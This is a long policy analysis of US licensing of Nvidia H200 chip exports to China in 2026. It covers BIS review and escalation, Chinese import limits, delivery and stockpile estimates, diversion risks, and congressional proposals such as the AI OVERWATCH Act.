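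A department may also have good reasons to withdraw an objection. Officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial to get more information from BIS, so a department might withdraw its objection after reading a background report. It should then give a reason, such as a new fact about the buyer or a new condition on the licence. It would be a bad sign if several departments withdrew objections on the same day without giving reasons.

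The most serious defect the allegations suggest is that escalation was skipped, but nothing made public so far proves it. The Information's report is consistent with the chair hearing the objections, deciding against them and waiting five days without receiving an appeal. It is also consistent with a licensing officer issuing the licence on Kessler's instruction. In the second case, the file would contain an objection but no decision by the chair, which investigators could easily confirm if they had access to it.

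Investigators should also ask why departments did not appeal. An assistant secretary who knew that the President had negotiated the sale himself might have seen no point in challenging it. In that case, the formal procedure would still be in place, but the main check on Commerce would have stopped working. Kessler alone could not be blamed for that, and replacing him would not fix it.

The evidence about conditions is better because Teter described under oath how he negotiated them. His testimony shows that buyers influenced the terms, but not that BIS dropped a condition that another department had been promised. That possibility is worth checking because BIS had removed conditions without consulting the departments in earlier cases that GAO examined. The most useful documents would be the draft Teter sent to the buyers, the version they sent back, the final terms and a record of which agencies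 had agreed to each change.

The evidence for incomplete vetting is the strongest of the five, mainly because of the empty offices at New Matrix and Maginfra. BIS may have done checks it has not disclosed, but it did not mention any visit to New Matrix's factory or any inquiry into the company's owners in its reply to the New York Times.

Kessler told Congress in July that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections to buy H200s, but did not say whether any inspection had taken place, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Teter, who had helped to negotiate the terms, could not recall five months later whether the licences required follow-up inspections.

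## From approval to delivery

On 11 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded all 21 of its H200-class licences as "Approved, not shipped". By 25 October Nvidia had sold China perhaps 60,000 to 90,000 of the chips, a tenth or less of the number approved. The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which decides for itself which companies may import the chips and in what quantities.

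A licence limits how much an exporter may ship. It doesn't require Nvidia to sell, the buyer to buy or China to let the chips in.

### The steps after a licence

| Step | Who acts | Record an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the licence conditions | Exporter, buyer, any assembler or installer | Written acknowledgements |
| Testing and tariff in the United States | Exporter, laboratory, US customs | Customs entry, duty payment, test results |
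| Chinese import permission | China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The NDRC's approval |
| Export | Exporter | Export declaration citing the licence |
| Delivery and installation | Distributor, assembler, buyer | Receipts and serial numbers |
| Reporting and inspection | Exporter, buyer, BIS | Reports to BIS, inspection records |

One licence can cover many shipments, as long as the total stays within the approved quantity. BIS can require the buyer and the other parties to accept the licence conditions in writing.

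The 2018 Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction that breaks the rules. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for each H200. At that price, an order of 75,000 chips would be worth about $2 billion, and the fine could reach about $4 billion. That should deter Nvidia, but the United States would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no assets abroad.

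Exporters can get China's permission, the third step, earlier in the process, and they have a good reason to do so. If Nvidia brings a batch into the United States for testing and Beijing then refuses the import, Nvidia will have paid a nonrefundable 25% tariff on chips it can't deliver.

The exporter files an electronic declaration for each licensed shipment, giving the licence number, quantity and value, and must keep its records for five years. BIS can use the declarations to count the chips that left the country, but it needs reports from the buyer or an inspection to learn where they are a year later.

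### What China allows, and why

The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, must approve every H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Companies have to state how many chips they want and why, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved by May.

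Beijing mainly worries about depending on a supplier that Washington controls. The sudden licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025 shows that the worry is reasonable. Chinese officials also want to protect the country's own chipmakers, and they have raised cybersecurity concerns about American chips.

But Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, especially for training. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials therefore allowed limited purchases for training and asked companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model), according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

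That division makes technical sense. Training a large model can use thousands of linked chips for weeks and needs mature software, and this is the work for which Chinese chips lag furthest behind Nvidia's. Inference is easier to split into separate jobs that weaker chips can handle. The policy allows American chips in where Chinese ones are least adequate and reserves much of the remaining market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. But it is hard to enforce, because a company can use the same H200s to train a model and then to run it.

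Beijing also wants most of the licensed chips to stay outside the mainland, reportedly to support mainland chipmakers. Regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which relayed a Financial Times report.

Hong Kong doesn't have enough data centres to house the chips that can't enter the mainland, and there are concerns about its electricity supply. If a company had an American licence for 100,000 H200s but could bring only 10,000 into the mainland, the other 90,000 would fill 11,250 eight-chip servers. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need up to roughly 115 megawatts before cooling. Several companies could not all find that much capacity in the city quickly.

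The policy may work because space in Hong Kong is scarce. If there were plenty, companies could run much of their mainland business from there and would need fewer Chinese chips. People familiar with the matter hoped that Beijing would gradually relax the limits, now Finance reported.

Beijing's restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from ordering other Nvidia products. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules. At list price the cards would cost over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October. The number delivered could also be much smaller than the number ordered.

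### Which licensed buyers can import

A company needs permission from both governments, so the real buyers are only those on which Washington and Beijing agree. The public record is incomplete, but it already shows how different the two selections are:

| Company | Named among US-approved buyers? | Reported Chinese position | Reported H200 deliveries by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yes | Limited purchases allowed | About 10,000 |
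| Tencent | Yes | Some imports allowed | About 10,000 |
| Alibaba | Yes | Limited purchases allowed | None specified |
| DeepSeek | No | Limited purchases allowed | None specified |
| Tesla's Shanghai unit | Yes | Not reported | None specified |

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a buyer that has Chinese approval but might be refused a US licence. Chinese officials told it in July that it could buy some H200s. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Commerce was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, although officials had flagged them as national security risks. AsiaOne attributed the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek might therefore be eligible for case-by-case review today, but could face a presumption of denial if a committee votes to add it to the list.

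Beijing's choices also affect how to judge the American review. The approvals easiest to defend, such as Tesla's, may matter little, because Chinese officials have favoured the leading AI developers, which need the chips for training. The first known deliveries went to Tencent and ByteDance, which are among the hardest buyers to review.

As a result, BIS can't defend its record by pointing to the average quality of its approvals. Carefully reviewing 15 low-risk companies does little for national security if Beijing blocks their imports and admits the chips for five high-risk ones. Reviewers can't know whom Beijing will choose, but they could reasonably expect it to favour the large AI developers, so they could spend more time on those companies' applications.

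### The delivery record from May to November

No H200s had been delivered when Reuters reported on the approvals in May. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports". Quaggin reported that he was counting "shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents", so his answer covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. It also covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, but not smuggled chips.

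The first substantial deliveries came that summer. On 19 August the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) added that a few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar quantities. The week before, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told customers they could resume orders, subject to the NDRC's approval.

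In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. One of its sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, which fits the August report.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter ending 25 October and said the company was "no longer shipping" the products to China.

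Three people told Reuters that, apart from these large deliveries, intermediaries had moved small quantities of H200s to the mainland by indirect routes. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The notice did not confirm delivery or say where the cards came from. The presence of an H200 in a Chinese data centre therefore does not prove that it was delivered under a licence. An inspector would have to match its serial number to an export record.

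Scarcity has made diversion more profitable. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is over $110,000 for each chip and its share of the server. A company that paid Nvidia $27,000 a chip could make a large profit by reselling even a few servers. Beijing's limits reduce the number of chips in China but also give licensed buyers a stronger motive to break the US licence conditions.

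### How many chips $2.4 billion represents

Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but one can estimate it from the price per chip. Reuters reported a price of $27,000, which is the low end of the range. The high end is about $37,000, based on the roughly 2 million yuan that an eight-chip server sold for before prices tripled. That figure includes the rest of the server and a dealer's profit, so Nvidia's own price was probably lower.

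- $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips
- $2.4 billion ÷ $37,000 = about 65,000 chips

This is 7% to 10% of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May. But that total includes 150,000 AMD chips, and the sales figure covers only Nvidia. The share of the roughly 730,000 approved Nvidia chips is 9% to 12%. The true share is probably lower, because BIS seems to have granted more licences after May.

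Using the October resale prices would give a much smaller number of chips, but those prices reflect the shortage in China, not what Nvidia charges. A larger uncertainty is which chips the $2.4 billion covers, because Kress referred to licensed "Hopper data centre products", which include the weaker H20 as well as the H200. If some of the money came from H20s, Nvidia sold fewer H200s than these estimates suggest.

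The sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The US government's share was at most about $600 million, assuming the customs value of the chips was no higher than their sale price.

### Reconciling the accounts

Most of the apparent conflicts come from counting different things. For example, Kessler's "minimal" exports in July and Nvidia's $2.4 billion cover different periods. Nvidia's quarter began in late July, after he testified, and included the deliveries that the Financial Times reported in August.

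Hong Kong adds to the confusion because American export rules have treated it as part of China since December 2020, while China runs it as a separate customs territory. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore been exported to China under American rules but not yet imported into the mainland. As a result, the two governments' totals can differ by hundreds of thousands of chips and both be accurate.

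Nvidia's sales figure can also exceed the number of chips in mainland data centres. Four internet companies receiving 10,000 chips each would account for 40,000. The remaining 25,000 to 49,000 might have gone to other companies in smaller batches, or to buyers who took ownership in Hong Kong.

If the estimate of 600,000 chips is right, most of them must have been unsold stock. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, and Kessler's testimony suggests that few had been sold before that quarter. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and many of these may be among the 600,000.

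If so, nearly all of those chips entered Hong Kong between mid-July and early November. Under the January rule, they should first have gone through the United States for testing and been subject to a tariff. At a customs value of $20,000 each, the duty on 600,000 chips would be $3 billion, more than Nvidia earned from its licensed sales that quarter. It would be strange for Nvidia to pay that much before Beijing had agreed to let the chips in.

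There are at least three possible explanations. Nvidia may have taken that risk because it expected permission soon, Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stock, or some of the chips may have gone to Hong Kong directly from Asia. A direct shipment would have needed a separate licence, reviewed under a presumption of denial. US customs records could largely settle the question, since they should show how many H200s entered the country, had duty paid on them and left for Hong Kong. Investigators should also check whether the licences named the warehouses.

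### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress did not explain the halt. The obvious explanation is Beijing's limits, since Nvidia gains nothing by adding to a stockpile in Hong Kong. If Chinese officials intended to let in only a small number of chips for training, Nvidia may have filled all the orders they had allowed.

Nvidia may also have had its own reasons for stopping shipments. Kress spoke within a week of Jensen Huang's resignation, when the company's China business was under political scrutiny. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board has also set up a national security committee, as Stanciuc noted. The timing suggests a link between the halt and Huang's resignation, but Kress did not give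 the date of the last shipment, so the halt may have begun before he left.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. This is weak evidence that sales will stay at zero, because in August Nvidia also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for a quarter in which they then brought in $2.4 billion. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence, though the board has since brought Huang back and he could reverse the decision.

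A halt by Nvidia would not necessarily stop deliveries. If Chinese companies or distributors already own some of the chips in Hong Kong, those chips could enter the mainland as soon as Beijing allowed it. AMD's licences are unaffected.

### What happens to unused licences

An unused licence stays valid until it expires. BIS licences normally last four years, so Nvidia's first H200 licence, from February 2026, would run until February 2030 unless the licence specifies a different date. Until then, Nvidia could resume shipments at any time, up to the approved quantity, without the Departments of Defense, State and Energy reviewing the buyer again. After that, it would have to apply again to ship any remaining chips.

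An approval depends on who the buyer is, but the buyer's customers and owners can change during the four years it lasts. A thorough review from March 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029. The H200 will be less valuable by then, but a large number of old chips can still train a capable model.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without waiting for a violation. For example, it could suspend the unused part of a licence until reviewers have rechecked the buyer, or reduce an approval from 75,000 chips to the 10,000 already delivered.

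The effect of revoking a licence depends on where the chips are. Revocation would stop the export of chips still in the United States. If the chips were in Hong Kong, delivering them to the buyer would probably become illegal under US rules, but US officials could not easily stop a lorry from taking them to Shenzhen. BIS could not recall chips already running in a mainland data centre, although the buyer would still need permission to resell them.

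BIS could re-examine the buyers during a halt without delaying any deliveries. Exporters would object that a licence is worth little if BIS reopens it whenever circumstances change. That objection is strong when chips are about to ship, but much weaker when shipments have already stopped.

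## Congressional oversight and proposals to change the process

If BIS did use the halt in shipments to re-examine its approved buyers, the public would probably not find out, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence files secret from nearly everyone outside the executive branch except Congress and its auditors at GAO. Congress is therefore the main outside check on a review while the result can still change. By December 2026, Congress was close to giving itself a formal role in approving chip sales.

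### Who can see a licence file

The Act requires BIS to withhold applications, licences and the information behind its decisions from the public, even in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. The Secretary of Commerce can allow release by determining that it is in the national interest.

BIS must give licensing information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls if its chairman or senior minority member asks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, can therefore demand the same records as its chairman, Brian Mast. The committee may not publish what exporters submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

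Mast relied on the Act when he released the H200 records on 19 November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. The committee's announcement attributes the release to Mast's own authority and doesn't mention a decision by the full committee. The committee should be able to show that it made such a decision, since it suspects BIS of skipping steps.

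The released summary left out the other departments' recommendations and the dates of BIS's decisions, which are the records an auditor most needs. Mast or Meeks could request both under the same provision.

A law passed in August 2025 also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications involving companies on the Entity List or the military end-user list. The big internet companies approved to buy H200s appear to be on neither list, so the annual report would not cover the sales that Congress is debating.

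### Whether licences should be public

Exporters have good reasons to want their licence applications kept secret. An application can reveal prices, technical details and a customer's plans. Huawei, for example, would benefit from knowing how many Nvidia chips Tencent intended to buy and when. Exporters might also disclose less if they expected publication, which would make review harder because reviewers depend heavily on what exporters tell them.

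Secrecy can protect investigations too, because a published refusal might warn a front company that officials had identified it. It also protects companies from unproven suspicions. Mast's committee wrote of "possible chip-smuggling fronts" and released documents naming the assemblers, so readers could easily link the accusation to a company that no prosecutor has charged.

The New Matrix case is the best argument for disclosure. Once reporters knew the company's name, they could visit its office and search its ownership records, and they found problems that BIS has never said it noticed. Publishing the names of buyers and assemblers would let journalists, researchers and competitors do some of this vetting at no cost to BIS. These outsiders would make mistakes, but BIS could check their findings before acting on them.

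Disclosure by a committee chairman can be selective, and Mast is the sponsor of a bill to restrict these sales. BIS said Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. A full list of denials might have made the reviewers look more careful than the approvals alone did.

A narrower rule could require BIS to publish the buyer, the assembler and the quantity soon after each approval, while keeping prices, technical details and intelligence secret. H200s took months to arrive after BIS approved them, so outsiders would have had time to raise concerns before delivery. The rule would help with weak vetting, but would not reveal whether Commerce had overridden another department. It would burden exporters most, because their competitors would learn who their customers were.

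### What the hearings added

On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had been "minimal". That was consistent with the delivery record, but in that answer he did not disclose that BIS had approved 879,868 chips two months earlier. The number approved matters more for judging the reviews, because officials had to examine the buyer whether or not Beijing later let the chips in.

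The committee questioned Jensen Huang the longest, in a closed interview under oath on 1 December. He was Nvidia's chief executive at the time, though some articles, including Gioino (2026), *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, still called him the former chief executive after the interview. Nvidia had announced his resignation on 12 November, but the board reinstated him as chief executive, president and director on 23 November, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

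President Trump took credit for the reinstatement and said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The President hears the last appeal in a dispute over a chip sale, so a defence secretary who wanted to stop an Nvidia licence would have to persuade someone who had negotiated the H200 deal with Huang and then helped him get his job back.

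The interview record runs to 253 pages, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", together about one a page. The session lasted nearly 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

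The count is a poor measure of how evasive Huang was, because the chief executive of a company this large may not know how many chips one customer bought. Huang said that Tim Teter, the general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. But the next day Teter could not recall whether the H200 licences required follow-up inspections. Their answers did not give Congress a clear account of how Nvidia had checked its buyers.

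*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reported that Huang was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology, including by its customers, and would defer to the US government. Yet the January rule requires the exporter to confirm that no military user is involved. If BIS relies on Nvidia's confirmation and Nvidia relies on BIS to identify dangerous buyers, neither may have properly investigated the buyer.

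The same summary noted that Huang said in 2025, when he was not under oath, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview, he accepted that smuggling happens. That change should make reviewers more doubtful of the Nvidia and AMD applications that rated every buyer's diversion risk as "low".

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that distribution to end customers was complex and that the system did not yet fully prevent smuggling, according to EconoTimes. The House intelligence committee asked him to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December, and Meeks expects further scrutiny of the H200 sales in 2027, as EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reported.

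### Megaspeed and trust in Commerce

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the House committee is investigating, is not among the known H200 buyers, but its case is a test of how quickly Commerce acts on a warning.

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer, which is much faster than having a committee add the customer to the Entity List. Nvidia said it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce investigators had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, according to Gioino.

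Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. If Bessent is right, Commerce was slow to act against a suspicious buyer while it was also slow to process routine licences. That would weaken its claim that the public can trust the national security reviews it does in private.

There are innocent explanations for the delay. Investigators might have avoided a formal warning so that Megaspeed would not learn of the inquiry, or they might have lacked evidence. Other departments share responsibility for the Entity List and could also have pressed for a vote. Bessent was criticising a colleague during a scandal, and Lutnick's department may have a different account.

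Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The list would also help an auditor of the H200 licences, because it would show whether BIS had warned one exporter about a company and later approved the same company on another exporter's application.

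Congress should ask what Nvidia told the government about Megaspeed. A committee member asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether chief executive Jensen Huang might have wanted him to approach officials as a favour to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer doesn't show that Jensen Huang had that motive or that the Commerce Department did anything in response. Records of Nvidia's contacts with officials would be better evidence.

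### The AI OVERWATCH Act: chips and buyers

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted against it, and Darrell Issa, also a Republican, abstained by voting "present".

The AI Overwatch Act would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons. Congress has reviewed major foreign arms sales since 1976, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) argued that Congress should also oversee exports of other technologies that shift military power. The bill sets two performance thresholds for chips exported to China. Chips above the lower threshold would require a licence and notice to Congress, and BIS would have to refuse every application for chips above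 the higher one.

In June 2026 Mast offered a detailed version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would set the main licence threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and the main ban threshold at 21,000, the same figure as in BIS's January rule. Less powerful chips would also need a licence if they have fast memory. The amendment would ban any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

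| Chip | TPP | Treatment under the June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,400 | Licence and notice, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licence and notice |
| MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | Licence and notice |
| B200 | 36,000 | Banned |
| A new data-centre chip released in 2027 | 5,000 | Banned |

The ban also covers chips with a performance density (TPP divided by chip area) of 21 or more. The H200's processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

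The last row of the table shows the strictest part of the design. Nvidia could not sell the new chip to China, even though it has less than a third of the H200's processing performance. Chinese companies could still apply for models from 2025 and earlier, which will become less valuable every year. The drawback is that Nvidia and AMD could not develop new data-centre chips for China above that level, even ones the government considered harmless.

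The amendment exempts chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The exemption would cover ordinary gaming products, but a company can install a graphics card in a data centre whatever its maker intended.

The buyer test covers any company that is located in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It also covers companies with the same ties to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and the State Department could add other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company would therefore face the same procedure for a data centre in Japan as for one in Shanghai.

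### A stricter standard for the buyer

At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence, including its conditions. It would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly. BIS would have to state that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise.

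The amendment would make the standard for buyers much clearer. Officials can currently decide that Tencent's indirect affiliation with the armed forces is too slight to make it a military end user. The amendment would require them to certify that the government had no information linking Tencent even indirectly to military capabilities, which would be very hard while the Pentagon's notice cites such a link. The amendment does not mention the Pentagon's list, but it could exclude many of the companies on it.

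If officials applied it honestly, it could also exclude nearly every other large buyer. A cloud company with thousands of customers probably serves a police department or a shipyard, and nobody can be sure what a company will do in future. BIS would also have trouble calling a safeguard "verifiable" when inspections in China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. A less careful official could sign the certification anyway and trust that nobody would disprove it.

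The amendment would improve vetting mainly because BIS would have to send Congress the analyses behind its certifications. A reviewer who knew Meeks's staff would read the file would have a strong reason to find out where New Matrix's factory was. But the amendment specifically requires only the name of the final recipient or user. The assembler would probably appear in the application, but BIS would not have to certify anything about it.

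Congress would also need staff to read the applications. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year from its January rule, or roughly two a week. The committees could probably study the largest sales closely, but not every sale.

### Congress's power to block a sale

BIS could not issue the licence during the 30 days, and Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

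The amendment also lacks a fast-track procedure to force a vote, so congressional leaders could stop a resolution by letting the 30 days pass. Congress would gain information and some time to object in public, which might embarrass officials into dropping a bad sale, but it could rarely block one that the President supported.

A resolution could include no licensing information except the chips' type, performance and quantity, and who would receive them. Prices and the rest of the file would stay confidential. This is close to the narrower disclosure rule described above, except that the public would learn about a sale only if someone in Congress tried to stop it.

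The notice would add 30 days to the process, or 60 if BIS sent it between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break. A review that used the full 90 days could take 120 or 150 days. The application that BIS approved within 25 days in the spring could have taken as little as 55 days. The added time would make rushed approvals harder, but it would not help exporters whose routine applications are stuck in the queue.

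Issa wanted to move the congressional review to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production of the chips, according to Roll Call. It could then run at the same time as the executive branch's review. But Congress would see the application before the other departments had examined the buyer or anyone had written the licence conditions, so it would have much less to judge.

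The June amendment would also end every existing licence for a covered chip to a Chinese company on the day the law took effect. BIS would then have to refuse every new application within one business day, until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the ban would depend on how quickly the department finished it.

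Ending the licences would be a crude fix for bad reviews, because Tesla's Shanghai unit would lose its approval along with the buyers that worry Congress. But it would make BIS review every buyer again under the new standard, and Nvidia had already stopped shipping by November.

### Objections to the bill

The administration's main public objection was that the bill would limit the President. Roll Call reported that in January David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". Mast replied that he was continuing Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. He also said that his final text drew on technical advice from the administration.

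After the November disclosure, Bessent said no further limits were needed. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, pointing to the new controls on remote access, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He addressed which chips China may have, but not how officials choose the buyers, where the evidence of failure is strongest.

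Issa objected that "Congress is not a good regulator". His objection has some merit, since members of Congress face lobbying and elections, and few know much about Chinese corporate ownership. But BIS would still make the decisions, and Congress would mostly review them in time to object.

Nvidia's leaders disagree with the policy behind the bill. Huang has argued that restrictions protect Huawei, and according to the committees' index to the interview, he thought selling even Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. Some critics of the sales think the bill is too weak. Meeks supported it, but had introduced his own bill to ban H200 sales outright. A ban would remove the need to decide which buyers are acceptable, but it would also end the whole licensed trade.

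### What the Operating Committee would vote on

Mast's June amendment would require a majority vote of the Operating Committee only for changes to the chips' technical definitions. The under secretary who runs BIS could propose a change starting 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. He would have to consult the two congressional committees, update the strategy and win the vote. The change also could not harm national security.

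Suppose the under secretary wanted to raise the threshold for a ban from 21,000 to 40,000, which would make the B200 eligible for a licence. Commerce has one of four votes and would need two of the other three departments to agree, so the change would fail if Defense and State both opposed it. Two departments could also block a proposal to tighten the limits, because the same vote would apply.

The amendment would not put individual licences to a vote. If Defense objected to a sale of 75,000 H200s to one company, the chair could still approve it alone, and Defense would have to appeal. BIS would have to prepare its certifications to Congress "in coordination with" the other departments, but the amendment does not define coordination or require BIS to report their objections. Congress could therefore receive a file on a sale without learning that Defense had opposed it.

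The amendment therefore does less to fix the problem of overridden objections than it does to fix the other faults. McCormick's separate proposal for majority voting in the committee, which would cover exports to China, addresses the problem more directly. A simpler remedy would be for BIS to include each department's recommendation in the papers it sends Congress. This would cost almost nothing, although officials might write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their advice.

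### More staff for BIS

Representatives Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, proposed the BIS STRENGTH Act in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department appoint 25 "highly qualified technical experts" and pay them competitively within existing federal limits, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. Kamlager-Dove said the loss of career specialists over the previous year had significantly weakened BIS.

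If each expert cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total would be $6.25 million, less than 3% of the $235 million that Congress was then considering for BIS. Shreve's office presented the bill as a way to help the administration make informed decisions, and he had not criticised the H200 sales. The administration has asked for a larger budget, so it has little reason to object in principle to more spending.

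Unlike the other proposals, hiring more staff could make reviews both faster and better. Technical experts would help most with questions about chips, such as whether a new model exceeds the limits, but the known failures concern people and companies. In the New Matrix case, an analyst who reads Chinese ownership records or an officer in China who could arrange a visit would have been more useful than another engineer.

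New staff would not help a reviewer who could not open BIS's background reports, or one whose superiors had already decided to approve the sale. Hiring and training new staff would also take time.

### The push for a law by the end of the year

When they released Huang's transcript on 4 December, Mast and Moolenaar called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. The defence bill was the obvious way to do this, because Congress passes one every year. Supporters had tried this the previous year, but negotiators removed their provision, which would have made chip companies serve American customers first. It had support in both parties, and Nvidia opposed it.

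Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who calls the Senate measure "SI Overwatch", argued that the hearing with Huang had shown the need to act now. He also claimed that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the "highest-end chips". IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that the survey he cited found 57% in favour of strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips and 36% against. On a separate question, 64% favoured making the prevention of a Chinese military advantage the first priority in semiconductor trade policy. Neither question was about the H200, which is no longer among the most advanced chips.

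On 8 December negotiators from the two chambers released a final text of the defence bill that includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was expected to adopt new export controls within days. The text also includes two other chip-export bills, one of which is the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025 to require ways of verifying where exported chips are. Verification would help to detect diversion after a sale but would not help to decide who may buy.

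Putting the measure in the defence policy bill makes it much harder for Trump to veto, since he would have to reject the whole bill. He vetoed such a bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The negotiated text may differ from Mast's June amendment. If it still includes the clause ending current licences, every unused H200 approval for a Chinese company will lapse on the day the bill becomes law.
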